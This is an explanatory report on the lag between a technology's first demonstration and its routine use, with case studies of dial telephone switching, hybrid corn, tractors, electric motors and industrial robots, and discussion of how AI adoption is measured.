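# The lag between demonstrated AI capability and deployed automation

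## What is deployment lag, and how can it be measured?

Deployment lag is the time from the first credible demonstration that a machine can do a task to its routine use for that task in a stated share of workplaces. Telephone switching is a well-documented case. In the early decades of the telephone, a human operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in March 1889 and formed a company that built an automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana. He also offered the technology to the Bell System, the network of the dominant American telephone company, AT&T. Bell decided against it, according to a Richmond Fed history of the switch.

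AT&T connected its first dial telephones about thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It was the largest employer in the United States in the 1920s, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switched to dial on June 4, 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to two main causes. AT&T had built its billing, numbering, directories and customer service around operators and had to rework all of them, and converting to dial saved little money in small towns.

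### Which two dates?

The length of a deployment lag depends on which events mark its start and end. People who quote a lag may be measuring from or to the first laboratory demonstration, the first commercial use, the date when half of the potential users had the technology, or saturation, when nearly everyone who will ever use it does so. The choice changes the answer severalfold. For the telephone switch, thirty years and ninety years are both correct.

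| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Strowger's invention, 1889 | AT&T's first dial service, 1919 | about 31 years |
| Strowger's invention, 1889 | Half of Bell telephones, 1930s | 41 to 51 years |
| AT&T's first dial service, 1919 | Half of Bell telephones, 1930s | 11 to 21 years |
| AT&T's first dial service, 1919 | Last manual exchange, 1978 | about 59 years |
| Strowger's invention, 1889 | Last manual exchange, 1978 | about 89 years |

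The start of a deployment lag is harder to date than its end. For example, independent telephone companies bought Strowger automatic switches long before AT&T did, mostly for small rural exchanges that could not keep an operator on duty around the clock. In AT&T's own pilot tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment produced no real savings and no better service than operators gave. Its engineers tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907 but needed about another decade to match operators on connection times and error rates. In 1917 AT&T began to recommend automatic switching to its subsidiaries for large cities with several exchanges.

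The machine demonstrated in 1889 could connect calls, but not yet as quickly and accurately as the operators in a big city. Counting from 1889 therefore includes both three decades of engineering and the time AT&T spent installing a switch that already worked. Counting from 1917 excludes the engineering, and the lag is then roughly 20 years or less until half of Bell telephones had automatic switching. For measuring deployment lag, a demonstration is "credible" when it covers the same task at the standard the workplace needs.

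*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) dates the invention of the diesel locomotive to 1912 and its first use in the United States to 1925. Diesels were still only about 10% of American locomotives in 1945, but almost 90% by 1955. Most of the lag came before diesels began to replace steam in large numbers, and the replacement itself took about a decade.

Some economic studies of how technologies spread between countries, reviewed by Stokey, use "adoption lag" for the time until a country's *first* use of a technology, and treat the spread within the country separately. Their lags are not comparable with the time until half of all users have adopted a technology.

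### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Following Joseph Schumpeter, economists usually divide this history into three stages. Invention produces a new method or device, innovation turns it into something a business can buy and use, and diffusion spreads it from its first users to the rest of its potential users. The encyclopedia article *Innovation* separates two lags, one between invention and first practical use and the other between early use and general use. Deployment lag, as defined above, usually includes both.

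Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to take decades, apply the scheme to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" to mean developing products that use them. A review in the online law journal Jotwell applies the terms to legal work. Building the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting widespread adoption of the tool among law firms is diffusion.

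The stages overlap in practice. Early versions of a product often have serious faults, and much development happens after the first sale. The switch AT&T installed in its last exchanges was much better than the one Strowger patented, which makes it harder to claim that the same technology took ninety years to spread.

### The logistic curve

The usual path of adoption over time is an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, turned this shape into a measuring instrument. Zvi Griliches, an economist, wanted to know why American farmers in some regions had switched to hybrid seed corn so much earlier and faster than in others. Griliches fitted the same type of curve, the logistic function, to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each area:

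P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of potential use that the technology has reached in year t. K is the ceiling on that share, which need not be 100%. The number b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve reaches half its ceiling when a + bt = 0, or t = −a/b.

The curve bends because the growth rate equals b × (1 − P/K). While use is rare, the bracket is close to 1 and use grows by the same proportion every year, about 50% when b = 0.4. As P approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero.

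A common summary of speed is the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, and it depends on b alone. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

The left side is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197, at 10% of the ceiling and ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.197, at 90%. So bt must rise by 4.394 between those two points, which takes 4.39/b years.

In an invented example, engineers demonstrate a parcel-sorting machine in year 0, and 1,000 warehouses might use it. With K = 80%, b = 0.4 and a = −6, the curve reaches half of its ceiling, 400 warehouses, in year 15. It reaches half of *all* warehouses, 500, a little after year 16. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/0.4, or about 11 years, from about year 9.5 to year 20.5. A report could accurately give the lag as 11, 15 or 16 years, depending on which measure it uses.

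The 10% and 90% marks are also a convention. *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that several rules for dating the fast phase of a logistic curve differ only in the percentages they imply. One rule, which draws a straight line through the steepest point, is equivalent to measuring from about 12% to 88% of the ceiling. Another, which uses the curve's third derivative, is equivalent to measuring from about 21% to 79%. For the parcel sorter, the first rule gives a fast phase of 10 years and the second gives 6.6 years, though both use the same adoption curve.

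The logistic curve also never touches zero or reaches K, so it can't be used to date first use or full saturation. Griliches set the starting point as the year in which an area reached 10%. Because the formula describes a technology's spread only once it is under way, the time between a demonstration and the first few users has to come from the historical record.

### What counts as use?

Feigenbaum and Gross define automation narrowly, as the replacement of human labour in a task, which need not remove a whole job. A machine that helps a person do the task assists but does not automate it. For example, a better switchboard helped operators connect calls, while a dial exchange connected calls without an operator. After a town switched to dial, operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. Part of their old work passed to customers, who had to learn to dial.

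Predictions about AI and jobs also draw this distinction. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) lists the automation of some jobs separately from productivity gains when AI augments certain tasks. A law firm whose lawyers draft contracts with a language model and then check every line has adopted the technology without automating contract drafting, and may never automate it. Most firms can therefore be using a technology years before most have automated anything with it, so a lag measured to adoption understates the lag to automation.

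The adoption rate is the share of potential users, such as plants, firms or workers, that use a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much each user uses it, measured for example by robots per plant or the share of tasks given to AI. The two can differ widely for years. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed at the first attempt. Farmers doubted the new seed and tried it on a small part of their land, so the share of farmers who had tried it was much higher than the share of acreage planted with it.

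American data on AI show the same gap, and a second one that comes from the unit of count. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from the last weeks of 2025:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work every day of the previous week | 12% |
| Labour force at firms that use AI | 78% |

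Much of the spread comes from differences in firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they account for only 27% of employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment, and they adopt AI the most. Counting firms gives small and large ones equal weight. Counting the labour force at adopting firms can overstate AI use, because it includes every employee of a large company even if only one department uses AI. Allen treats this second measure as an upper bound on access to the tools at work.

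Survey wording also affects measured adoption. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The measured rate in manufacturing more than doubled between the old series and the new one, rising by 7.5 percentage points. This increase mainly reflects the change of question, so treating the two series as one would overstate how quickly AI use spread.

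Measured adoption also depends on whether one counts occupations or tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, compared with more than 40% of job tasks.

The measured lag for dial telephones also depends on what is counted as a user. By 1940, 60% of Bell's telephones were dial, but only 332 of the 2,992 American cities that Feigenbaum and Gross sampled, or 11%, had any dial service. The big cities had switched first. Among the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98% had at least partly switched by 1940, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Dial service had therefore reached "half of potential users" by 1940 if each telephone counts as a user, but was still decades from that point if each city does.

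Share of output is often the best measure of adoption's economic effect. If the 100 biggest of the 1,000 warehouses handle half of all parcels and buy the sorter first, adoption is 10% by warehouse but 50% by output. Output data are hard to get, however. Edwin Mansfield, who studied twelve industrial innovations in 1961, had no production figures, so he counted the large firms that had adopted each one.

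### When the curve stops rising

When adoption of a technology levels off at 40% of its potential users, it may still be rising slowly or it may have reached its ceiling. The two cases are hard to distinguish from early data. The table compares the hypothetical parcel sorter, which has a ceiling of 80%, with a second machine that has the same adoption speed, a ceiling of 40% and a slightly earlier adoption curve (a = −5.31).

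| Year | Share of warehouses, ceiling 80% | Share of warehouses, ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| 20 | 70.5% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 78.6% | 39.6% |

For ten years, adoption of the two machines looks nearly the same. While use is rare, the formula is close to K × exp(a + bt), so a higher a can offset a lower K. Later, adoption of the second machine seems to stall. Someone who assumed that every warehouse would eventually buy one would report a long lag, even though both machines take 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceilings.

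Low adoption of hybrid corn had different causes in different regions. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, planted close to 100% of their corn acreage with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at roughly 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation, so more time would not have closed the gap. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948, twelve years behind parts of Iowa, largely because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Measuring the lag from the first Iowa hybrids therefore exaggerates how long Southern farmers hesitated.

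A pause in adoption can also be a real delay. Dial service spread more slowly after the Great Depression and again during the Second World War, when the government restricted copper, and then picked up. We can test for a delay by asking whether the remaining non-users would gain by switching at current prices. Most non-users in western Kansas would not have gained.

That test has to be repeated as the machine improves, because the ceiling can change. Better hybrids or a better market for corn would have raised the ceiling in Kansas. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange switched to dial in 1978, and an automatic switch for such a small place would probably have lost money in 1930. Some of the telephone's ninety-year lag therefore came from a ceiling that rose slowly as equipment improved and towns grew, and AT&T could not have shortened that part by deciding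 faster.

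## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

Estimates of how long earlier technologies took to spread range from under a year to more than a century. They vary partly because they use different start and end dates, and partly because the technologies differed in how much buyers gained and how much else buyers had to change.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn took about 15 years to go from a practical breeding method to commercial seed, but it then spread unusually fast. In 1918 Donald Jones, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed a way of crossing corn that made hybrid seed practical to produce. Experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first distributed their own hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

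Griliches fitted logistic curves to 31 states and to 132 smaller districts within them. The fitted curves for four states give these dates and speeds:

| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

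Georgia's farmers had to wait for suitable hybrid corn seed, but they then switched faster than Tennessee's. Griliches explained when each area started using hybrids mainly by the decisions of seed producers, and how fast it switched mainly by those of farmers. A hybrid bred for Iowa did not suit Georgia, so breeders had to repeat much of their work for each region, and seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn. Griliches reported a rank correlation of about 0.7 between an area's density of corn and its starting date, or 0.9 without the Southeast.

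Griliches tested whether farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where switching was more profitable. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the old varieties almost everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre than those on poor land. Yield and average corn acreage per farm together explained 57 to 69% of the variation in adoption speed between districts, depending on the version of the regression. In the best-fitting version, districts with twice the yield adopted about 48% faster, and districts with twice the corn acreage per farm adopted about 36% faster.

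The regression cannot fully separate profit from other causes. Griliches acknowledged that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, so slow adoption might reflect either. Weather may have mattered too. Sutch's *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn* examines the very bad harvests of 1934 and 1936. If hybrids withstood drought better than the old varieties, those years gave farmers a reason to switch that long-run average yields do not capture.

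### Industrial machines and tractors

Corn farmers could try a new seed on a few acres, but most of the innovations that Mansfield studied required a firm to buy expensive equipment. The innovations came from coal mining, iron and steel, brewing, and railroads. On average, half of the large firms in an industry had adopted an innovation within 7.8 years of the first firm's adoption. The fastest innovation took 0.9 years and the slowest took 15. These figures leave out small firms and the years between an invention and its first commercial use.

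In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation when more of its competitors already have, because their experience reduces the risk. The chance also rises with the innovation's profitability and falls with the size of the investment. Adoption therefore follows a logistic curve. It starts slowly because there is little experience to learn from, speeds up as more firms adopt, and slows again when few firms are left.

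Tractors took much longer. The working paper version of Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* gives their adoption time as more than 50 years. The paper's model of American farms between 1910 and 1960 reproduces the slow adoption by having farmers choose the cheaper method each year, without the obstacles that many economists used to blame for the delay. Tractors kept getting better, so waiting often made sense. More importantly, horses needed a lot of labour, so they became the more expensive choice only when farm wages rose.

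Suppose a tractor costs $150 a year more than a team of horses and saves 600 hours of work a year. It pays for itself only once wages pass 25 cents an hour. A farmer who waits until then has made no mistake, and better information would not speed up the purchase. Even though the model fits well, other factors, such as trouble getting credit, could have caused some of the delay. But the fit does mean that a 50-year lag is not in itself evidence of inertia.

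### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came long after its adoption began. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used it in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

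A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines according to their distance from the shaft.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and building. This saved some energy but left the work organised as before. Later, they gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order materials moved through production. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labour.

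Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about the 1920s, some forty years after the first generating stations. David's main explanation, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that it did not pay to replace factories before they wore out. For example, if a new electric plant cost $400,000 and saved $20,000 a year, tearing down a sound steam plant to build it would return only 5% a year. But if the old plant had worn out and a new steam plant would cost $350,000, the electric one would cost only $50,000 more and return 40% a year on the difference.

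David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) links the new factory layout to a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. Measured gains came only after years of reorganisation, a pattern economists now call the productivity J-curve.

### Telephone switching

AT&T faced a similar problem with automatic switching, because so much of its business depended on operators. Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might refuse to automate even one task. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, involves its own task and a task shared by all activities, here the connecting of calls. Automating either task saves α/2 of the activity's cost. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves a further β, because the two then fit together. The cost of an activity is therefore:

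- 1 − β if both tasks are manual
- 1 − α/2 if only the shared task is automatic
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, these costs are 0.85 with no automation, 0.90 with only the switching automated, and 0.65 with everything automated. Automating only the switching raises the firm's costs, even though the switch works and saves labour. Automating everything cuts costs by almost a quarter, but the firm has to pay for changes in every activity. Whenever β is greater than α/2, partial automation can't save money, however cheap the machine is.

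AT&T also had to change telephone numbers. Callers in large cities asked the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a numeric dial could not transmit a name. AT&T therefore printed letters next to the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

Automatic telephone switching saved little in small towns because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the savings from automatic switching grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers.

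AT&T's engineers had expected the new system to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly 50% after the changeover, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew.

Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to go from its first automatic exchange to its last manual one, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the American delay was not unusual. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might explain its slowness, and state-owned postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia. The comparison therefore doesn't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

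### Are lags getting shorter?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner after invention. A widely available 2008 draft of the paper gives 47 years. Both figures measure the time until a technology first arrived in a country.

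Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They inferred when a technology arrived in a country from how its use grew afterwards, since growth is steep just after arrival and then flattens towards a long-run trend. They had to discard 43% of their country-and-technology pairs because the estimates were imprecise or put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

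Grouping their 31 technologies by date of invention, and giving each technology equal weight, produces a steep decline:

| Invented | Technologies | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1779–1840 | 6, including steam and motor ships, railways and the telegraph | 82 years |
| 1855–1912 | 11, including the telephone, electricity and cars | 46 years |
| 1924–1983 | 11, including solar power, personal computers and the internet | 22 years |
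| 1991–2009 | 3 generations of mobile networks (2G, 3G and 4G) | 6 years |

The fall from 82 to 46 years is probably real, because even the later of these two groups had most of a century for long lags to appear. The last row is much weaker evidence, because Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009 and have data only to 2023, so no country in their sample could have a lag of more than 14 years. A country that first gets 4G in 2035 will have a lag of 26 years, but it can't be in the average yet. The same problem affects the 1924–1983 group to a lesser degree.

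The technologies also have different starting points. Fink and colleagues date each mobile network from its first commercial service, when it already worked well enough to sell. They date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954, with an average lag of 56 years, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, with an average lag of 37 years. For mobile networks, the data also count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

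Adoption lags have fallen more slowly in rich countries than in poorer ones, and rich countries are the better guide to how long leading economies take to use a technology after it is demonstrated. Fink and colleagues estimate by regression that the lag falls by about half in advanced economies, and by about 70% in developing ones, for every century later that a technology was invented. Much of the worldwide decline therefore comes from poorer countries getting new technologies sooner.

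Earlier adoption of a technology has not always led to heavy use. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in when they first adopted technologies but widened in how widely they eventually used them. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gap between countries in level of use closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that the spread of a technology does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively it is used.

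The cases here show no clear trend over time in how quickly technologies spread within a single country. Iowa's farmers replaced their seed in about five years in the 1930s, faster than most of the large firms Mansfield studied replaced their equipment. Differences between technologies are much larger than any visible change over time.

### Is the historical record a fair sample?

Most of these studies cover only technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and Mansfield chose important innovations. A machine that worked in a demonstration but never found a market has no adoption date, so it cannot be included in the average.

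In an invented example, engineers demonstrate ten machines. Six reach half of their potential users, after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 years, and four never do. The median lag among the six successes is 22.5 years, but it takes 30 years for five of the ten machines to reach that point. Nobody knows in advance whether a newly demonstrated machine will succeed, so a median based only on past successes is too optimistic.

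A list of famous cases would be biased in the other direction, making long lags look normal. Economists have studied the telephone switch, the tractor and the electric motor closely because their slow spread needed explaining. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without major changes in medical practice. Mansfield's twelve innovations are less exposed to this bias because they include both very fast and fairly slow cases, but they still leave out the failures.

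Nobody has a complete list of past demonstrations, so the size of either bias is unknown. The historical averages are less useful for forecasting how fast a new technology will spread than for explaining why some earlier ones spread faster than others.

### How does software differ?

In these cases, the first adopters were usually those who gained most, such as Iowa's corn farmers and telephone companies in large cities. The technology also kept improving as it spread, which brought in users who would not have profited from the first version. Both patterns should apply to software.

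Some causes of delay apply much less to software. A software company can copy a program for almost nothing and deliver an improved version to all its customers at once, whereas AT&T had to rewire each exchange. A firm can usually adopt software without waiting for a building to wear out. Corn breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, while a general-purpose program may need only modest adaptation.

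Organisations still have to reorganise work when they adopt a new technology. Feigenbaum and Gross describe how the US Internal Revenue Service began using computers to process tax returns in the 1960s. It had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers, move work from local branches to central offices, and review the organisation of the whole agency. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed inventory software and trained staff, and their suppliers had to print codes on the packaging.

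Other software fits into existing work with few changes. Feigenbaum and Gross cite AI that detects fraud in financial transactions, which a bank can add to a process it already runs. They contrast it with an online shop that uses AI to predict what customers want and ships the goods before they order. Even with very good predictions, that shop would need changes such as a new system for handling returns.

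## How long have industrial robots taken to reach factories?

General Motors put the first factory robot, an arm called Unimate, to work in New Jersey in the early 1960s. In 2018, only about one in twelve German manufacturing plants used a robot, although Germany is Europe's largest robot market. Large firms started much earlier. Across ten American industries, it took an average of about 12 years after the first firm in an industry began using robots for half of its major firms to do so.

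An industrial robot, under the standard international definition, is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes and can do several kinds of job. This includes a welding arm in a car plant, but not a machine that repeats one fixed sequence or an arm that a person steers.

### The first large users

The 12-year figure comes from *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988), which uses data from random samples of 100 major American firms and 75 major Japanese ones. For each industry, Mansfield counted the years from the industry's first use of a robot until half of the major potential users had started using robots.

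| | 9 years or less | 15 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Other machinery (1), steel (3), aerospace (7), car parts (8) | Cars and trucks (15), machine tools and industrial machinery (16), electrical equipment (17), farm and construction machinery (18), appliances (19), nonferrous metals (20) |
| Japan | Electrical equipment (2), cars (6), metals (9) | Machinery (15) |

The ten American industries took 12 years on average, but four took 8 years or less and the other six took 15 or more. Mansfield advised considerable caution about the one-year figure for the "other machinery" industry because it comes from so few firms. Without it, the average rises to almost 14 years. American carmakers took 15 years, although they had the first robots.

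Robots spread slowly even compared with other factory equipment. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions and were an important forerunner of robots, took about 5 years on average to reach half of their major potential users, compared with 7.8 years for the twelve innovations in Mansfield's 1961 study.

In Japan the average for robots was 8 years. Mansfield found that Japan's later start could account for the whole difference from the United States, because Japanese firms could draw on earlier experience there and elsewhere. The two countries differed far more in how heavily firms used robots. In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American firms, depending on the industry, in considerable part because they accepted lower returns on the investment.

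These times don't include the years before an industry got its first robot. An industry that got its first robot in 1970 and then took the average 12 years would have reached the halfway point in 1982, about twenty years after Unimate.

*International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987), written at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, compared countries instead of firms, using robot density, the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers. Density reflects intensity of use, so it can rise even if no additional plants adopt robots. Japan's robot association counted fixed-sequence machines and hand-steered arms as robots, so Tani removed them from the Japanese total.

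On a logarithmic scale, density in six large economies rose along nearly parallel lines. The common growth rate was about 47% a year, fast enough to double density in less than two years. Because the lines were parallel, Tani could express the gap between two countries as a number of years. The regression put the United States 4.3 years behind Japan, West Germany 4.9, Italy 5.8, France 6.3 and Britain 7.5. (The paper's own summary gives a slightly different range, 4.4 to 7.8 years.)

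These lags would have been a poor guide to how robots would spread in the countries behind Japan, although Tani suggested using them to predict it. Japan had about 75 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 1985, and growth of 47% a year would have taken it past 3,500 by 1995. In 2024 it had 446, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. If the two counts are comparable, Japan's density grew by less than 5% a year from 1985 to 2024. Germany had 449 in 2024, so it no longer lagged behind Japan.

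### How many factories use robots?

Very few factories may have a robot even if half of the major firms own one. Large surveys of robot use in individual plants were rare until the late 2010s.

For *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) added questions on robots to the 2019 round of a national employer survey. They used answers from 15,307 plants, 3,257 of them in manufacturing. The US Census Bureau asked a sample of about 50,000 manufacturing plants similar questions each year from 2018 to 2020. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 2018 survey.

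*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) identifies robot users in Denmark from customs records of imported robots and a survey by the national statistics office. *Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers* (Leigh, Lee and Kraft, 2022) uses its own American survey, which received 428 valid replies.

| Country and year | What the source counts | Share with robots | Users' share of manufacturing | Source |
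|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | Plants | 5.16% | – | Deng and colleagues |
| Germany, 2018 | Plants | 8.22% | about 30% of jobs | Deng and colleagues |
| United States, 2018 | Plants, without the smallest | 9.8% | 22.5% of jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| United States, 2019 | Plants, without the smallest | 11.1% | 25.7% of jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| United States, 2018 | Plants with ten or more employees | 27.1% | – | Leigh and colleagues |
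| Denmark, about 2018 | Firms | 31% | about half of sales | Humlum |

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used Spanish data for some of the earliest research on robots in individual firms. They found that larger firms and exporters were more likely to adopt robots, and Deng and colleagues found the same in Germany. The Spanish survey records whether a firm uses robots but not how many it has, so it can't be used to measure how unevenly robots are distributed across firms.

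In every country with a figure for jobs or sales, manufacturers that use robots account for a much larger share of jobs or sales than of firms. Danish robot users were on average 2.61 times the size of other firms. At 31% of firms, they would make 0.31 × 2.61 / (0.31 × 2.61 + 0.69), or 54%, of all sales, which is consistent with Humlum's sales figure. Firms with robots therefore made about half of Danish manufacturing sales while more than two-thirds of manufacturing firms still had no robots.

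In the American figures, robot use rises steeply with plant size. The ranges below cover plants of different ages, but age made little difference.

| Employees at the plant | Share using robots, United States, 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1–19 | 2–4% |
| 20–99 | 8–9% |
| 100–249 | 19–20% |
| 250 or more | 26–29% |

Plant size predicted robot use much better than the size of the parent firm, so a small plant is unlikely to have a robot even if it belongs to a large company. Most plants with 250 or more employees had no robots either.

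### Who has most of the robots?

Among German manufacturing plants that used robots in 2018, the median plant had two, the top tenth averaged 40, and the top fiftieth averaged 141. Across the whole German economy, the top 5% of robot-using plants owned 52% of all robots. Only 1.55% of German plants used robots, so this group made up about one in 1,300 of all plants.

Large car factories explain only part of this. Deng and colleagues found that robots were also very unevenly spread among manufacturers outside the car industry, and within almost every manufacturing industry. Plastics and motor vehicles had the highest adoption rates, but about three-quarters of their plants had no robot. Adoption was 5.9% in the food industry and 4.2% in precision and optical equipment.

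Robots are also concentrated geographically. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked American metropolitan and smaller urban areas by the number of robots in their factories. The top tenth had more than 77% of the robots, and in half the areas almost no plants reported any. Differences between industries don't fully explain this. In the quarter of states with the highest rates, 39% of plants making cars and other transport equipment used robots, compared with less than 1% in the quarter with the lowest.

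*Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (2025), the later version of their study, finds that a plant is more likely to have robots if others in the same area and industry do. This suggests that plants may influence their neighbours, but they could all be responding to something else, such as a nearby firm that installs robots.

Robots appear to have begun reaching smaller plants. Leigh and colleagues compared American plants that had used robots for more than ten years with those that had started more recently. The early adopters averaged 162 employees and the later ones 48. More than a quarter of the early adopters were in car-related industries, compared with 7% of the later ones.

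New adopters still add relatively few of the robots in manufacturing. The number of robots in German manufacturing grew by 44% between 2014 and 2018. Plants that already had robots in 2014 contributed about 31 percentage points of that growth, and new adopters contributed 13. Outside manufacturing, where robots were much newer, the number grew by 132%, and new adopters contributed 114 points.

### Why do the adoption rates differ so much?

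The two American surveys in 2018 produced rates of 9.8% and 27.1%, which can't both describe the same group of factories. The table also seems to put the United States ahead of Germany, although Germany has long had more robots per worker. Most of these discrepancies arise because the researchers counted different groups and asked different questions.

Small plants matter most in the comparison with Germany. The Census Bureau surveys only a sample of the roughly 102,000 larger American plants. About 187,000 others are too small to be included. If 3% of these small plants have robots, about the same rate as among surveyed plants with fewer than 20 employees, the rate for all American plants would be about 5.4%, compared with Germany's 8.2%. This correction is rough, but it is large enough to move the American rate from above Germany's to below it.

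Counting firms instead of plants raises the adoption rate, because one robot in one plant makes the whole firm a user. A company with ten plants and a robot in one of them has an adoption rate of 100% by firm and 10% by plant. This helps explain why adoption is lower in the recent surveys than in Mansfield's study, which found that half of the major firms in many American industries had begun using robots by the 1980s. Mansfield also chose industries where robots were useful and counted only potential users, while the Census Bureau surveys all kinds of manufacturing.

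The same respondents can give different answers when a question is worded differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at single-plant manufacturers that had answered two different Census Bureau surveys. In one survey, 14.1% reported using robots, compared with 20.2% in the other. Only 10.3% reported robots in both, less than half of those that reported them in at least one.

Two surveys of the same firms produced adoption rates six percentage points apart, which is twice the rise in German adoption from 2014 to 2018. The survey with the lower rate gave more detailed guidance on which equipment to include and covered one year rather than three. Some firms may also have remembered wrongly or changed their equipment between the two periods.

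The 27.1% rate needs the most caution. Leigh and colleagues invited 8,100 plants to take part, and 5.3% gave valid replies. They left out plants with fewer than ten employees and counted automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move materials around a factory) as robots. They weighted the replies to match the mix of plant sizes, industries and regions, but weighting can't correct for managers being less likely to reply if their plants had no robots. In the Census Bureau's much larger survey, only plants with 250 or more employees had rates as high as 27%.

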